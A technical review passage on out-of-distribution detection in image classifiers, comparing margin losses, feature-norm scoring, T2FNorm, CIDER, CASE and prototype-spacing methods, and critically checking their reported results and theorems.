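Ravikumar and colleagues found that margin-trained networks were very poorly calibrated, and they attribute the networks' poor detection to this. They trace the poor calibration to the projection step, which scales every feature vector to length 1 and so discards any information in the length.

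Besides the projection, the margin and the scale probably contribute to the bad calibration. The margin is applied to the true-class logit only during training. With two classes, a scale of 10 and a margin of 17.2°, a vector at 22.8° from its own class direction and 60° from the other has a true-class probability of 0.935 in training and 0.985 at test time. A scale copied from face recognition also inflates confidence. With ten classes and $s = 64$, a vector whose largest cosine is only 0.1 above the other nine gets a probability of 0.985.

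A poorly calibrated classifier can still detect out-of-distribution inputs well, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Discarding the length of the feature vector is more serious, because two very different inputs can then get exactly the same score, and no later adjustment of the probabilities can separate them.

### Restoring the length at test time

The remedy leaves training as it is and skips the projection at inference. In its simplest form, with the weight vectors still at length 1, the logit of class $k$ changes from $s\cos\theta_k$ to

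$$f_k = \|z\|\cos\theta_k$$

Multiplying all the cosines by the same positive number changes the confidence but not which cosine is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

Suppose the feature vectors of two inputs are both 40° from the first of two class directions and 60° from the second. One vector has length 20 and the other has length 4.

| | Logits | Top probability | Negative energy |
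|---|---|---|---|
| Either input, projected, with $s = 10$ | 7.66 and 5.00 | 0.935 | 7.73 |
| Length 20, not projected | 15.32 and 10.00 | 0.995 | 15.33 |
| Length 4, not projected | 3.06 and 2.00 | 0.74 | 3.36 |

The projection gives the two inputs identical scores for any value of $s$. Without it, both the softmax probability and the energy score would rate the longer vector as more likely to be in-distribution.

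This helps only if OOD inputs have shorter feature vectors than ID inputs. If the vector of length 20 belongs to the OOD input, the unprojected scores rank the pair in the wrong order, which is worse than the tie. Nguyen and colleagues found that natural OOD images can have long feature vectors, so shorter OOD vectors can't be assumed for every network.

Skipping the projection also removes a limit on the network's confidence, because projected logits always lie between $-s$ and $s$. Without the projection, a long enough feature vector can bring the confidence close to 1, as in the ReLU networks of Hein and colleagues.

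### The reported gains

With the projection skipped, Ravikumar and colleagues report an improvement of 3.42% in AUROC and 6.26% in AUPR on existing detectors such as ODIN, Mahalanobis and the energy score. The abstract does not break these overall figures down by detector or specify the datasets, margin or scale.

AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve. If ID is the positive class, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID, and recall is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the relative sizes of the test sets. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as ID and 26,032 SVHN images as OOD, a random score has an AUPR of about 28% if ID is the positive class and about 72% if OOD is. The 6.26% gain in AUPR is therefore not directly comparable with the 3.42% gain in AUROC.

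The Mahalanobis detector uses feature vectors and does not use the logits, so skipping the projection changes its score only if it would otherwise have received projected vectors. Any other gain for this detector must come from how the margin changed the features during training.

For ODIN and energy, the gain could come from the margin, training on normalised features, or restoring the length. Training a network on normalised features with zero margin and scoring it without the projection would show how much the margin adds. Two research groups had already tested versions of this design.

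### T2FNorm

Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2024), in *T2FNorm*, normalise the features in training and leave them unnormalised for OOD scoring. During training, the network scales each feature vector $z$ to a fixed length and passes it to an ordinary last layer, which computes the logits for the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$h = \frac{z}{\tau\|z\|}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, every input to the last layer has length 10. The weight vectors are not normalized, and there is no margin. At test time, the network uses $h$ to choose the class but computes the detection score from the unnormalized $z/\tau$.

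Regmi and colleagues argue that the hidden units learn to respond to patterns that define the known classes. An OOD image lacks most of these patterns, so it should activate the units weakly and have a short feature vector. If the detector normalised the feature vectors, those from weak and strong responses would have the same length.

They measured the lengths in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The ratio in the last column is their measure of separability.

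| Training | Mean length, ID | Mean length, OOD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

LogitNorm, an earlier loss, normalises the logit vector instead of the feature vector. In the standard network, ID feature vectors were on average only 13% longer than OOD ones, so length barely separates the two. After training with T2FNorm, ID vectors were six times as long as OOD vectors. The assumption behind the unprojected score therefore holds much better in a network trained on normalised features than in a standard one.

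With $\tau = 0.1$, the average ID vector has length 9 when the score is computed, close to the 10 used in training, and the average OOD vector has length 1.5. If a vector of length 10 gives the top class a logit 6 higher than another class, then a vector in the same direction gives a difference of 5.4 at length 9 and 0.9 at length 1.5, ignoring biases. With only these two classes, the top probabilities are 0.996 at length 9 and 0.71 at length 1.5.

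The ratio compares averages over all OOD images, so it doesn't show how much the two groups overlap or whether near-OOD images have feature vectors as short as those of far-OOD images. Most of the nine OOD sets in the main experiments, such as house numbers, digits and textures, look very different from CIFAR images.

### What T2FNorm improved

Regmi and colleagues trained each type of network five times, for 100 epochs. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC in percent, averaged over a ResNet-18, a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet:

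| ID set | Score | Standard | LogitNorm | T2FNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax probability | 51.9 / 90.9 | 22.9 / 95.8 | 21.0 / 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 34.5 / 92.0 | 55.3 / 86.7 | 20.1 / 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax probability | 79.4 / 77.1 | 67.6 / 82.0 | 65.1 / 83.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 75.0 / 80.1 | 68.5 / 77.5 | 63.0 / 83.6 |

T2FNorm performed best of the three in every row. Its lead over LogitNorm is small when the softmax probability is the detection score and large when energy is, partly because LogitNorm raised the energy score's FPR95 on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet from 30.3% to 73.9%. On CIFAR-100, even the best FPR95 is above 60%.

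With energy scoring, T2FNorm raised AUROC by 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 points on CIFAR-100. Ravikumar and colleagues report a gain of about the same size for the margin, though the comparison is rough because the studies may differ in datasets and networks. Normalised training with unnormalised scoring can evidently produce a gain of this size without a margin.

T2FNorm's advertised reductions in FPR95, 34% compared with standard training and 7% compared with LogitNorm, come from one favourable combination. The network was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the detector was DICE, which uses only the most important weights of the last layer. T2FNorm cut FPR95 from 54.5% with standard training to 20.5%, a difference of 34 percentage points. With the same network and detector on CIFAR-100, the reduction was 11.8 points.

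Other detectors also improved on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. FPR95 fell from 38.67% to 17.15% for ODIN, from 41.58% to 18.54% for ReAct, which caps unusually large activations, and from 55.54% to 18.08% for ASH, which removes or reshapes activations. Accuracy changed little, by between −0.60 and +0.21 points across the six combinations of network and ID set.

The most informative result is an ablation on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that keeps the trained network but also normalises the features for scoring. This raised FPR95 with the softmax probability from 19.7% to 48.66%, compared with 53.4% for standard training. Normalised training therefore lowered FPR95 by only about 5 points when the score excluded feature length, and by another 29 points when the score included it. This agrees with Ravikumar and colleagues' diagnosis that the projection at test time discards useful information.

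T2FNorm's detection and accuracy stayed good for $\tau$ between 0.05 and 1 but got much worse above 1 or at 0.01 and below. Even a $\tau$ of 1 works because the last layer, unlike ArcFace's, can compensate by lengthening its weight vectors.

### Why training might lengthen familiar features

Regmi and colleagues suggest that normalisation in training places ID features on a sphere, and point out that their mean length before normalisation was close to 1. But the loss doesn't reward a length of 1. It depends only on the direction of $z$, so $L(cz) = L(z)$ for any positive $c$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives

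$$z^\top\nabla_z L = 0$$

so the gradient is always at right angles to the feature vector. A network whose ID features all had length 5 would have the same loss as one with length 1. The measured value of 0.90 must depend on other parts of the training, such as weight decay, which continually shrinks the network's weights.

The absolute length still affects the detector. If the ID features had settled at length 5, the score would use vectors of length 50, and the softmax probabilities of many inputs could be too close to 1 to tell apart. So $\tau = 0.1$ may not work in a different training setup, even though it worked for three types of network here.

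The right angle also suggests why ID vectors end up longer. If training could move the feature vector directly, a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient would give a new length of

$$\|z - \eta\nabla_z L\|^2 = \|z\|^2 + \eta^2\|\nabla_z L\|^2$$

Each step would make the vector longer, while weight decay tends to shorten the features of all inputs. Both effects apply to ID inputs, but the lengthening affects OOD inputs only to the extent that they share features with the training data. This is only a plausible mechanism, because real training changes the network's weights and so moves the features of all inputs together.

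The same argument applies to ArcFace, which also normalises the features so that its loss depends only on directions. Feature length can therefore become informative in a margin-trained network even though the loss does not depend on it. We cannot tell from T2FNorm whether a margin makes the ratio of lengths larger or smaller.

### Feature length and Mahalanobis distance

Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023), in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, use length and direction as two separate signals. They train with the logit

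$$f_k = \frac{\cos\theta_k}{T}$$

with $T = 0.1$ for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and $T = 0.05$ for CIFAR-100. This is the normalised softmax that ArcFace starts from, with a scale of 10 or 20 and no margin.

They argue that the feature norm should be proportional to the probability that an input is ID. They write $D_{\text{in}}$ for the event that $x$ comes from the training distribution, and treat the cosine as proportional to the probability of class $c$ given that event:

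$$\frac{z^\top w_c/\|w_c\|}{\|z\|} \;\propto\; P(y=c\mid x, D_{\text{in}}) = \frac{P(y=c,\,D_{\text{in}}\mid x)}{P(D_{\text{in}}\mid x)}$$

The claim that $\|z\| \propto P(D_{\text{in}}\mid x)$ comes from matching the denominators of two equal fractions, on the grounds that only the numerators depend on the class. This does not follow, because multiplying the top and bottom of either fraction by a positive function of $x$ can change its denominator without changing its value. Cosines can also be negative, so they cannot in general equal probabilities. Evidence for using the norm to detect out-of-distribution inputs therefore has to come from measurements.

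Noh and colleagues trained DenseNets on CIFAR-10 and compared the feature norms of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The two distributions overlapped heavily with standard training and very little with the cosine loss. When they blended CIFAR-10 images with SVHN images, the feature norm tended to fall as the share of SVHN increased. However, blending may itself shorten the feature vector by obscuring the content of both images, so blends of two CIFAR-10 images would be a useful control.

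The second signal is the Mahalanobis distance. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the class probabilities must have the form

$$P(y=c\mid z) = \frac{\exp\!\left(\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c\right)}{\sum_j \exp\!\left(\mu_j^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac12\mu_j^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_j + \log\beta_j\right)}$$

where $\beta_c$ reflects how common class $c$ is. The exponents are linear in $z$ apart from a constant. A cosine softmax has exponents that are linear in $z/\|z\|$ instead, so it doesn't fit Gaussian features of varying length. Noh and colleagues therefore compute the distance in the last block of layers from the normalised features. In their plots of a DenseNet trained on SVHN, this greatly reduced the overlap between ID and OOD inputs. Normalised features cannot be exactly Gaussian either, since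 they lie on a sphere, but the approximation can be useful if each class occupies a small patch of it.

The final score divides the norm by the product of the distances $M_B$ from all the blocks $B$:

$$S(x) = \frac{\|z\|}{\prod_B M_B(x)}, \qquad \log S(x) = \log\|z\| - \sum_B \log M_B(x)$$

In logarithmic form, every block and the feature norm get the same weight, so the method avoids tuning. A familiar input should have a long feature vector and lie close to a class mean, both of which raise the score.

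### Results with the combined score

The 2023 DenseNet results are averages over six OOD sets and, for the new score, five training runs. Noh and colleagues took the other detectors' figures from earlier papers.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, AUROC / FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 97.2 / 12.4 | 88.1 / 49.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 95.1 / 14.9 | 93.4 / 25.0 |
| Generalized ODIN | 99.0 / 5.0 | 97.4 / 13.4 |
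| Gram matrices | 99.2 / 3.6 | 97.3 / 11.2 |
| Norm and Mahalanobis distance | 99.6 / 1.5 | 98.3 / 9.0 |

Generalized ODIN changes the classifier's last layer so that tuning requires no OOD examples. The Gram-matrix detector checks whether correlations between features stay within the range found in training.

The combined score has the best averages, but the Gram-matrix detector had a higher AUROC in seven of the twelve comparisons. The Gram-matrix detector's averages were lower because of one OOD set, cropped LSUN images, where it scored 97.5% for CIFAR-10 and 91.4% for CIFAR-100, compared with 99.9% and 98.9% for the combined score. Without that set, it would have the higher average for both datasets. However, it takes about 0.35 seconds per image, compared with 0.018 for the combined score.

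The six test sets do not include CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which is one of the standard near-OOD tests. The table shows only the combined score, so the contribution of feature length can't be separated from that of the distances, which are computed from several layers.

Weighting the layers equally doesn't work for every dataset. For ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes, Noh and colleagues tested each layer by rotating training images by 90° and treating them as OOD. The last layer's distance had an AUROC above 80%, while the earlier layers' distances were near 50%, so they kept only the last. Their detector averaged 92.5% over eight OOD sets. CSI, which uses a more elaborate contrastive training procedure, averaged 93.6% and was better on six of the eight. Most of the difference came from food photographs, where CSI scored 87.0% and their detector scored 80.4%.

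The method also works when the cosine loss is introduced late in training. Noh and colleagues took networks trained the standard way and fine-tuned only the last block and the classifier for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell to 0.7%, lower than with cosine training from the start, but accuracy dropped from 95.1% to 94.1%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 11.0%, somewhat worse than the original method's 9.0%, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.7%. When the cosine loss was used throughout training, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of standard training.

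### Detection by direction alone

The T2FNorm ablation does not prove that a detector needs feature length, because it tests the softmax probability on normalised features, which depends only on differences between logits. Suppose one feature vector has cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 to two class directions at right angles, and another has cosines of 0.5 and −0.3. Both differences are 0.8, so the softmax gives both vectors the same probabilities. The largest cosine separates them, because the first vector points much more closely along a class direction.

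In *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) replace the last layer with one that computes scaled cosines, and learn the scale during training. They detect OOD inputs by cosine similarity, with no settings to tune on OOD examples. *Deep Metric Learning-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2024) compares scaled-cosine training with softmax, ArcFace, CosFace and SphereFace training. Scaled-cosine training outperformed softmax training on CIFAR-10.

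A margin-trained network can provide further angular signals. *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) describes a detector trained with CosFace's margin and fixed, evenly spaced class directions. It splits the angle $\theta_i$ to class $i$ into two parts. The angle $\alpha$ lies between the feature vector and the subspace that contains all the class directions, and $\beta_i$ lies between the vector's projection onto that subspace and the direction of class $i$. The parts are related by

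$$\cos\theta_i = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta_i$$

In the example above, $\alpha$ is about 25° for the first vector and about 54° for the second, so the second has a much larger component that belongs to no class. The researchers report that using the two parts detected out-of-distribution inputs better than Generalized ODIN did.

The good results of *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* are further evidence that features can still hold useful information after their length is removed. Removing length does the most harm when the detector then uses only softmax probabilities. Restoring it may help less when the detector compares the features more directly.

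### A wide margin and a gentle slope

A team led by Jong-Seok Lee at KAIST in South Korea took another approach to overconfidence, combining an angular margin loss with weight regularization. KAIST Breakthroughs' *Advanced OOD detection for secure and reliable AI applications* (2025) describes the method, which the team published as an early-access article in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. The margin loss makes each class more compact and widens the space between classes. The regularization makes confidence rise more gradually across that space.

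The effect of the slope is easiest to see in an ordinary two-class classifier without biases. If a feature vector lies at distance $d$ from the decision boundary, on the side of class 1, the probability of class 1 is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\|w_1-w_2\|\,d}}$$

At the boundary, this probability rises by $\|w_1-w_2\|/4$ per unit of distance. Shorter weight vectors make the slope gentler. The table shows the top probabilities for a steep slope, with $\|w_1-w_2\| = 4$, and a gentle one, with $\|w_1-w_2\| = 1$. The OOD input is at distance 1, and the ID input is at distance 1.2 with a narrow margin or 3 with a wide one.

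| Slope | ID input, narrow margin | ID input, wide margin | OOD input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.992 | >0.999 | 0.982 |
| Gentle | 0.769 | 0.953 | 0.731 |

With a steep slope, the OOD input gets a confidence of 0.982 however wide the margin is. A gentle slope with a narrow margin lowers the OOD confidence, but it also lowers the ID confidence to nearly the same level. Only a wide margin and a gentle slope together give the ID input high confidence and the OOD input clearly lower confidence. This is also why the method needs compact classes, since many members of a scattered class would still lie on the slope.

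The slope alone doesn't change the ranking in this example. The input further from the boundary always has the higher probability, so AUROC stays the same. With more classes, the ranking can change. Suppose input A's top logit is 2 above one other logit, input B's top logit is 2.2 above two others, and the remaining logits are far lower for both inputs. A has the higher top probability, 0.88 against 0.82. If all the logits are five times as large, B has the higher top probability, because the gap to the nearest logit then matters more than the number of logits close to the top. Regularization can also change the ranking by changing the features that the network learns.

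KAIST Breakthroughs illustrates the idea with four classes and one OOD input. The margin loss produced tighter clusters than the softmax loss, and stronger regularization made the boundary gentler and lowered the OOD input's top probability. KAIST Breakthroughs doesn't specify which weights the regularization penalty affects. In plain ArcFace, shrinking the last layer's weight vectors would have no effect, because the loss scales them back to length 1 and the fixed scale $s$ controls the slope. The penalty must therefore act on earlier layers or on a version of the loss that depends on the length of the weight vectors.

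Shorter weight vectors make the slope gentler for both ID and OOD inputs, whereas a shorter feature vector lowers confidence only for the input it represents. Feature length can therefore change the ranking even with two classes, as it does for the inputs at 40° and 60°.

According to KAIST Breakthroughs, the method detected OOD inputs better than the other methods compared, with excellent accuracy and the shortest training and inference times. The account gives no figures for these claims and doesn't separate the effect of the margin from that of the regularization.

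## Losses that tighten classes and spread their prototypes

A margin loss produces compact, well separated classes indirectly, by making correct classification harder during training. Other losses do so directly, by giving each class a prototype, a vector that represents it, and pulling feature vectors towards the prototype of their own class. Some also push the prototypes apart. Among the main methods, CIDER computes prototypes by averaging features, CASE learns them by gradient descent, and Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding sets them before training starts.

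### Compactness and dispersion in CIDER

Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, proposed CIDER, which combines a compactness loss with a dispersion loss. A small extra network turns each image's features into a 128-dimensional vector, and CIDER scales this vector to length 1. If $z_i$ is the result for image $i$, $c(i)$ is its class and $\mu_c$ is the unit-length prototype of class $c$, the compactness loss over $N$ images is

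$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log\frac{\exp(z_i^\top\mu_{c(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^C\exp(z_i^\top\mu_j/\tau)}$$

This loss is the normalised softmax that ArcFace starts from, but with prototypes instead of learned weight vectors. It has no margin, and a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1 corresponds to a scale of 10. Ming and colleagues derive it by assuming that each class follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a round Gaussian on the surface of a sphere, and that all classes are equally concentrated. The denominator pushes each vector away from the other classes' prototypes, so the loss already separates the classes to some extent.

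The dispersion loss acts on the prototypes alone:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\;\log\Bigl(\operatorname*{mean}_{j\neq i}\; e^{\cos\theta_{ij}/\tau}\Bigr)$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the prototypes of classes $i$ and $j$, and both means run over the classes. The closest pairs dominate the inner mean. At $\tau = 0.1$, a pair of prototypes 60° apart contributes about 148 times as much as a pair 90° apart. The full loss is $L_{\text{dis}} + 2L_{\text{comp}}$.

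CIDER doesn't train the prototypes as weights. Each training image moves the prototype of its class slightly towards its own vector:

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)z}{\|\alpha\mu_c + (1-\alpha)z\|}$$

The gradient of the dispersion loss therefore has to act by updating the network, whose latest outputs enter these moving averages. Ming and colleagues also tried trainable prototypes on CIFAR-10, but FPR95 was 5.08 points higher than with moving averages, averaged over three runs.

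### Three prototypes on a circle

Three prototypes on a circle are best placed 120° apart. Every pair then has a cosine of −0.5, and the dispersion loss is −5. If they are bunched at 0°, 60° and 120°, it is about 4.5. The angle left over for OOD inputs depends on how widely each class spreads around its prototype:

| Each class occupies | All classes together | Free angle | Width of each gap | Chance that a random direction falls in a class |
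|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10° | 60° | 300° | 100° | 17% |
| ±40° | 240° | 120° | 40° | 67% |

The total free angle depends on how compact the classes are. If three classes of ±10° have prototypes bunched 60° apart, 300° is still free, but it is split into two gaps of 40° and one of 220°. Dispersion widens the narrow gaps, which helps if unfamiliar inputs tend to fall between similar classes. Ming and colleagues give the example of a fox, which resembles both a cat and a dog. A fox halfway between the two prototypes is 60° from each if they are 120° apart, but only 30° from each if they are 60° apart.

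Free space alone doesn't ensure detection, because OOD inputs don't land in random directions. The layers that respond to fur and ears in cats and dogs also compute a fox's features. If the network maps 90% of foxes into the cat arc, a detector that accepts the whole arc accepts those foxes too, however narrow the arc is. Tightening can also make detection worse. A network that learns to discard the differences between cats may also discard what distinguishes a fox from a cat, and move the fox from 25° away from the cat prototype to 5°. In sound monitoring, anomalies can end up close to compact classes in the same way.

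### Where the OOD images landed

Ming and colleagues measured this directly on CIFAR-10 test images and five OOD sets. The last column of the table shows how much further OOD images were from their nearest prototype than ID images were:

| Training | Between prototypes | From a feature vector to its own prototype | Extra angle for OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.17° | 24.53° | 12.04° |
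| Supervised contrastive | 75.50° | 22.08° | 29.86° |
| CIDER | 87.53° | 21.35° | 42.51° |

On average, CIDER kept OOD images out of the occupied regions. Compared with standard training, it made the classes only about 3° tighter but moved their prototypes 20° further apart.

The larger angles made little difference to detection on CIFAR-10. CIDER had an average FPR95 of 12.95%, against 13.66% for the contrastive network with the nearest-neighbour score. Sun and colleagues reported a lower figure, 11.07%, for their own contrastive network. Detection errors come from the OOD images that remain close to a prototype, and a larger average angle does not necessarily mean there are fewer of them.

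The gain was larger on CIFAR-100. With the nearest-neighbour score, a ResNet-34 trained with CIDER had an average FPR95 of 46.89% over five OOD sets, compared with 60.22% for contrastive training. AUROC rose by only 1.5 points, from 86.14% to 87.67%. About half of the reduction in FPR95 came from LSUN, where it fell from 48.99% to 16.16%. On Places365, CIDER's FPR95 was still 79.63%. The 46.89% average was obtained with whichever of several values of $\alpha$ did best on those same five sets, although three separate runs gave a similar mean of 46.45%.

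Removing each loss in turn gave the following AUROC on CIFAR-100. iSUN is another set of scenes.

| Loss | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | SVHN | Average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 79.63% | 85.75% | 84.45% | 87.21% | 91.33% | 85.67% | 75.19% |
| Dispersion only | 54.76% | 69.81% | 54.99% | 44.26% | 46.48% | 54.06% | 2.03% |
| Both | 73.43% | 96.33% | 82.98% | 90.42% | 95.16% | 87.67% | 75.35% |

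Dispersion alone is useless because nothing pulls an image toward its own prototype. Compactness alone reaches an average of 85.67%. Adding dispersion raises this by 2 points, but only because of LSUN; across the other four sets, the average falls by about 0.2 points. Ming and colleagues nonetheless conclude that dispersion is the key to strong detection.

The 6.2-point drop on Places365 is consistent with the concern about occupied regions. CIFAR-100 has classes such as forest, mountain and sea, so the network may reasonably place some photographs of scenes in them. The drop is less certain than the gain on LSUN, because AUROC on Places365 had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs. The 79.63% for compactness alone is also identical to CIDER's FPR95 on the same set, so it could be a copying error.

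### Squared distances in CASE

Feng, Jin and Wang, in *CASE*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, keep cross-entropy but replace the logits with negative squared distances to class centres. Both the feature vector $\hat z_i$ and the centres $\hat w_j$ have length 1, and a small extra layer computes a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1 for each image:

$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\sum_i\log\frac{\exp(-\|\hat z_i-\hat w_{y_i}\|^2/s_i)}{\sum_j\exp(-\|\hat z_i-\hat w_j\|^2/s_i)}$$

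Compactness here is the squared Euclidean distance from a feature vector to its class centre. For unit vectors, $\|\hat z-\hat w_j\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta_j$, and the constant 2 cancels in the softmax, leaving a softmax over $(2/s_i)\cos\theta_j$. The compactness loss is therefore another normalised softmax, except that the network sets the scale for each image.

The separability loss measures the squared distance between every pair of centres:

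$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^C\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\exp(-\|\hat w_j-\hat w_k\|^2)$$

The published CASE formula has no minus sign in the exponent. Minimising it as printed would pull the centres together, so the omission is presumably a misprint. With the sign restored, a pair of centres 60° apart contributes 2.7 times as much as a pair 90° apart, compared with 148 times in CIDER. CASE therefore puts much less emphasis on the closest pairs than CIDER does.

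Feng and colleagues averaged their results over nine OOD sets and five training runs. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC, both computed with the ODIN score. CESED, a loss from an earlier paper with Feng as first author, uses fixed, evenly spaced centres.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.53 / 88.41 | 77.18 / 78.14 |
| Generalized ODIN | 17.10 / 96.75 | 71.45 / 81.91 |
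| CESED | 25.29 / 95.33 | 52.47 / 87.52 |
| CASE | 20.18 / 96.12 | 47.34 / 88.70 |

CASE is the best of these on CIFAR-100, but Generalized ODIN is better on CIFAR-10, contrary to the paper's claim that CASE is best on both. The abstract reports a 37.11-point reduction in FPR95 on CIFAR-100. That figure compares CASE using ODIN with a standard network using the plain softmax probability, so it reflects changes in both the loss and the score. When both use ODIN, the reduction is 29.84 points.

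Even that reduction may come partly from a poorly trained baseline. The standard ResNet-18 misclassified 8.34% of CIFAR-10 test images, and the standard ResNet-34 misclassified 30.45% of CIFAR-100. In the original mixup study, a ResNet-18 with standard training had error rates of 5.6% and 25.6% on the same datasets. CASE's error rates of 4.93% and 25.44% are much closer to those than the baseline's are.

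The ablation on CIFAR-100 resembles CIDER's. Separability alone gave an AUROC of 48.51% and an error rate of 99.06%, both near chance. Compactness alone gave an FPR95 of 52.58% and an AUROC of 87.65%, and adding separability improved these to 47.34% and 88.70%.

Feng and colleagues attribute CASE's advantage over CESED to its learned centres, which can reflect how similar the classes are. The two methods also have different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the centres. The size of the advantage is unclear because another table in the paper lists CESED with the ODIN score at 59.67% instead of 52.47%. Without the separability loss, CASE's learned centres do about as well as CESED's fixed ones if the 52.47% figure is used for CESED.

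### Placing the prototypes before training

Zou, Wan and colleagues, in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, presented at AAAI in 2025, take the opposite view of fixed prototypes. They argue that CIDER can get stuck in a poor arrangement because it spreads the prototypes while the features are still changing. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the vectors of each class to get initial prototypes.
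2. Move only the prototypes, by gradient descent, until they are evenly spread.
3. Freeze the prototypes and train the network with the same compactness loss as CIDER.

For $K$ classes, the second step minimises

$$L_{\text{as}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^K\log\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\Bigl[\mu_i^\top\mu_j+\frac{1}{K-1}\Bigr]^2\right)$$

where $t$ is a temperature. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when every pair has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. Three classes are then 120° apart, ten classes 96.4° and a hundred classes 90.6°. CIDER's average of 87.53° for ten classes is therefore about 9° short of the maximum. Such an arrangement needs at least $K-1$ dimensions, so 128 are enough for CIFAR-100 but too few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

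With a hundred classes, spacing the prototypes evenly changes the average angle between them very little, because random directions in 128 dimensions are already close to 90° apart. But if the directions were random, the closest of the 4,950 pairs would typically be only about 70° apart, and even spacing widens that angle to 90.6°.

To justify this step, Zou and colleagues state a further theorem about the prototypes' total squared distance:

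$$\frac12\sum_{i\neq j}\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2 \le K^2$$

They claim that only even spacing reaches the upper limit, which is true for three classes but false for four or more. Expanding the squares shows that the left side equals $K^2-\|\sum_i\mu_i\|^2$, which reaches $K^2$ whenever the prototypes sum to zero. Two prototypes at 0° and two at 180° satisfy this, although the classes in each pair are then indistinguishable. The loss $L_{\text{as}}$ avoids this arrangement because it sets a target for every pair of prototypes.

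### The theorem about false positives

The main theorem of Zou and colleagues links dispersion to the false positive rate (FPR). It assumes a detection score based on distance and states

$$\text{FPR} \propto \frac{r_n}{r_o}, \qquad r_n = \mathbb{E}_c\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|z-\mu_c\|\,\big|\,y=c\bigr], \qquad r_o = \mathbb{E}_{c_1\neq c_2}\|\mu_{c_1}-\mu_{c_2}\|$$

Here $r_n$ is the average distance from a feature vector to its own prototype, and $r_o$ is the average distance between two prototypes. Tighter classes and wider spacing should both reduce false positives.

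The theorem sets the threshold at $\mathbb{E}(S)-\sigma(S)/\sqrt{a}$, where $S$ is the score of ID inputs, $\sigma(S)$ its standard deviation and $a$ the share of ID inputs that the detector may wrongly reject. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most this share scores below the threshold, whatever the distribution. At $a = 0.05$, the threshold is 4.47 standard deviations below the mean, whereas 1.64 would be enough if the scores followed a normal distribution. The theorem's threshold is therefore usually lower than the one used for FPR95 and lets more OOD inputs through.

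More importantly, neither $r_n$ nor $r_o$ depends on OOD inputs. Two networks can have identical class geometry even if one maps every fox into a gap and the other maps every fox onto the cat prototype. Their false positive rates on foxes would be close to 0 and 100% respectively, but their ratios $r_n/r_o$ would be the same. The constant of proportionality must therefore contain an assumption about where OOD inputs land, which is the point in question.

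The average distance between prototypes can also be large even when two classes almost coincide. The theorem doesn't cover the softmax probability or other scores that don't measure distance.

The angles that Ming and colleagues measured allow a rough check of the proportionality. Converted into distances, they give a ratio $r_n/r_o$ of about 0.38 for standard training and 0.31 for contrastive training, a reduction of 19%. FPR95 with the nearest-neighbour score fell by more than half, from 29.15% to 13.66%. The ratio and FPR95 both fell, in agreement with the theorem, but not proportionally, presumably because contrastive training also changed where the network embedded the OOD images.

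In the experiments of Zou and colleagues on CIFAR-100, their method had an FPR95 of 43.52% and an AUROC of 87.82%, compared with 48.89% and 87.39% for CIDER. But CIDER's figures in its original paper are 46.89% and 87.67%, which reduces the lead to 3.4 points of FPR95 and 0.15 points of AUROC. With the Mahalanobis score, the new method had an FPR95 of 44.61%, while CIDER had 49.37% in the newer paper but 44.39% in its original paper. Whether the new method detects better depends on which CIDER figures one uses, and independent reruns would help settle the question. The new method is more clearly faster to train, taking 50 seconds per epoch compared with 131 for CIDER.

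It is also unclear whether maximal dispersion is the best target. Evenly spaced prototypes place cats as far from dogs as from trucks. CASE did better with learned centres than CESED did with evenly spaced ones, but their training objectives also differ, which could explain the result.

### Classes of unequal size

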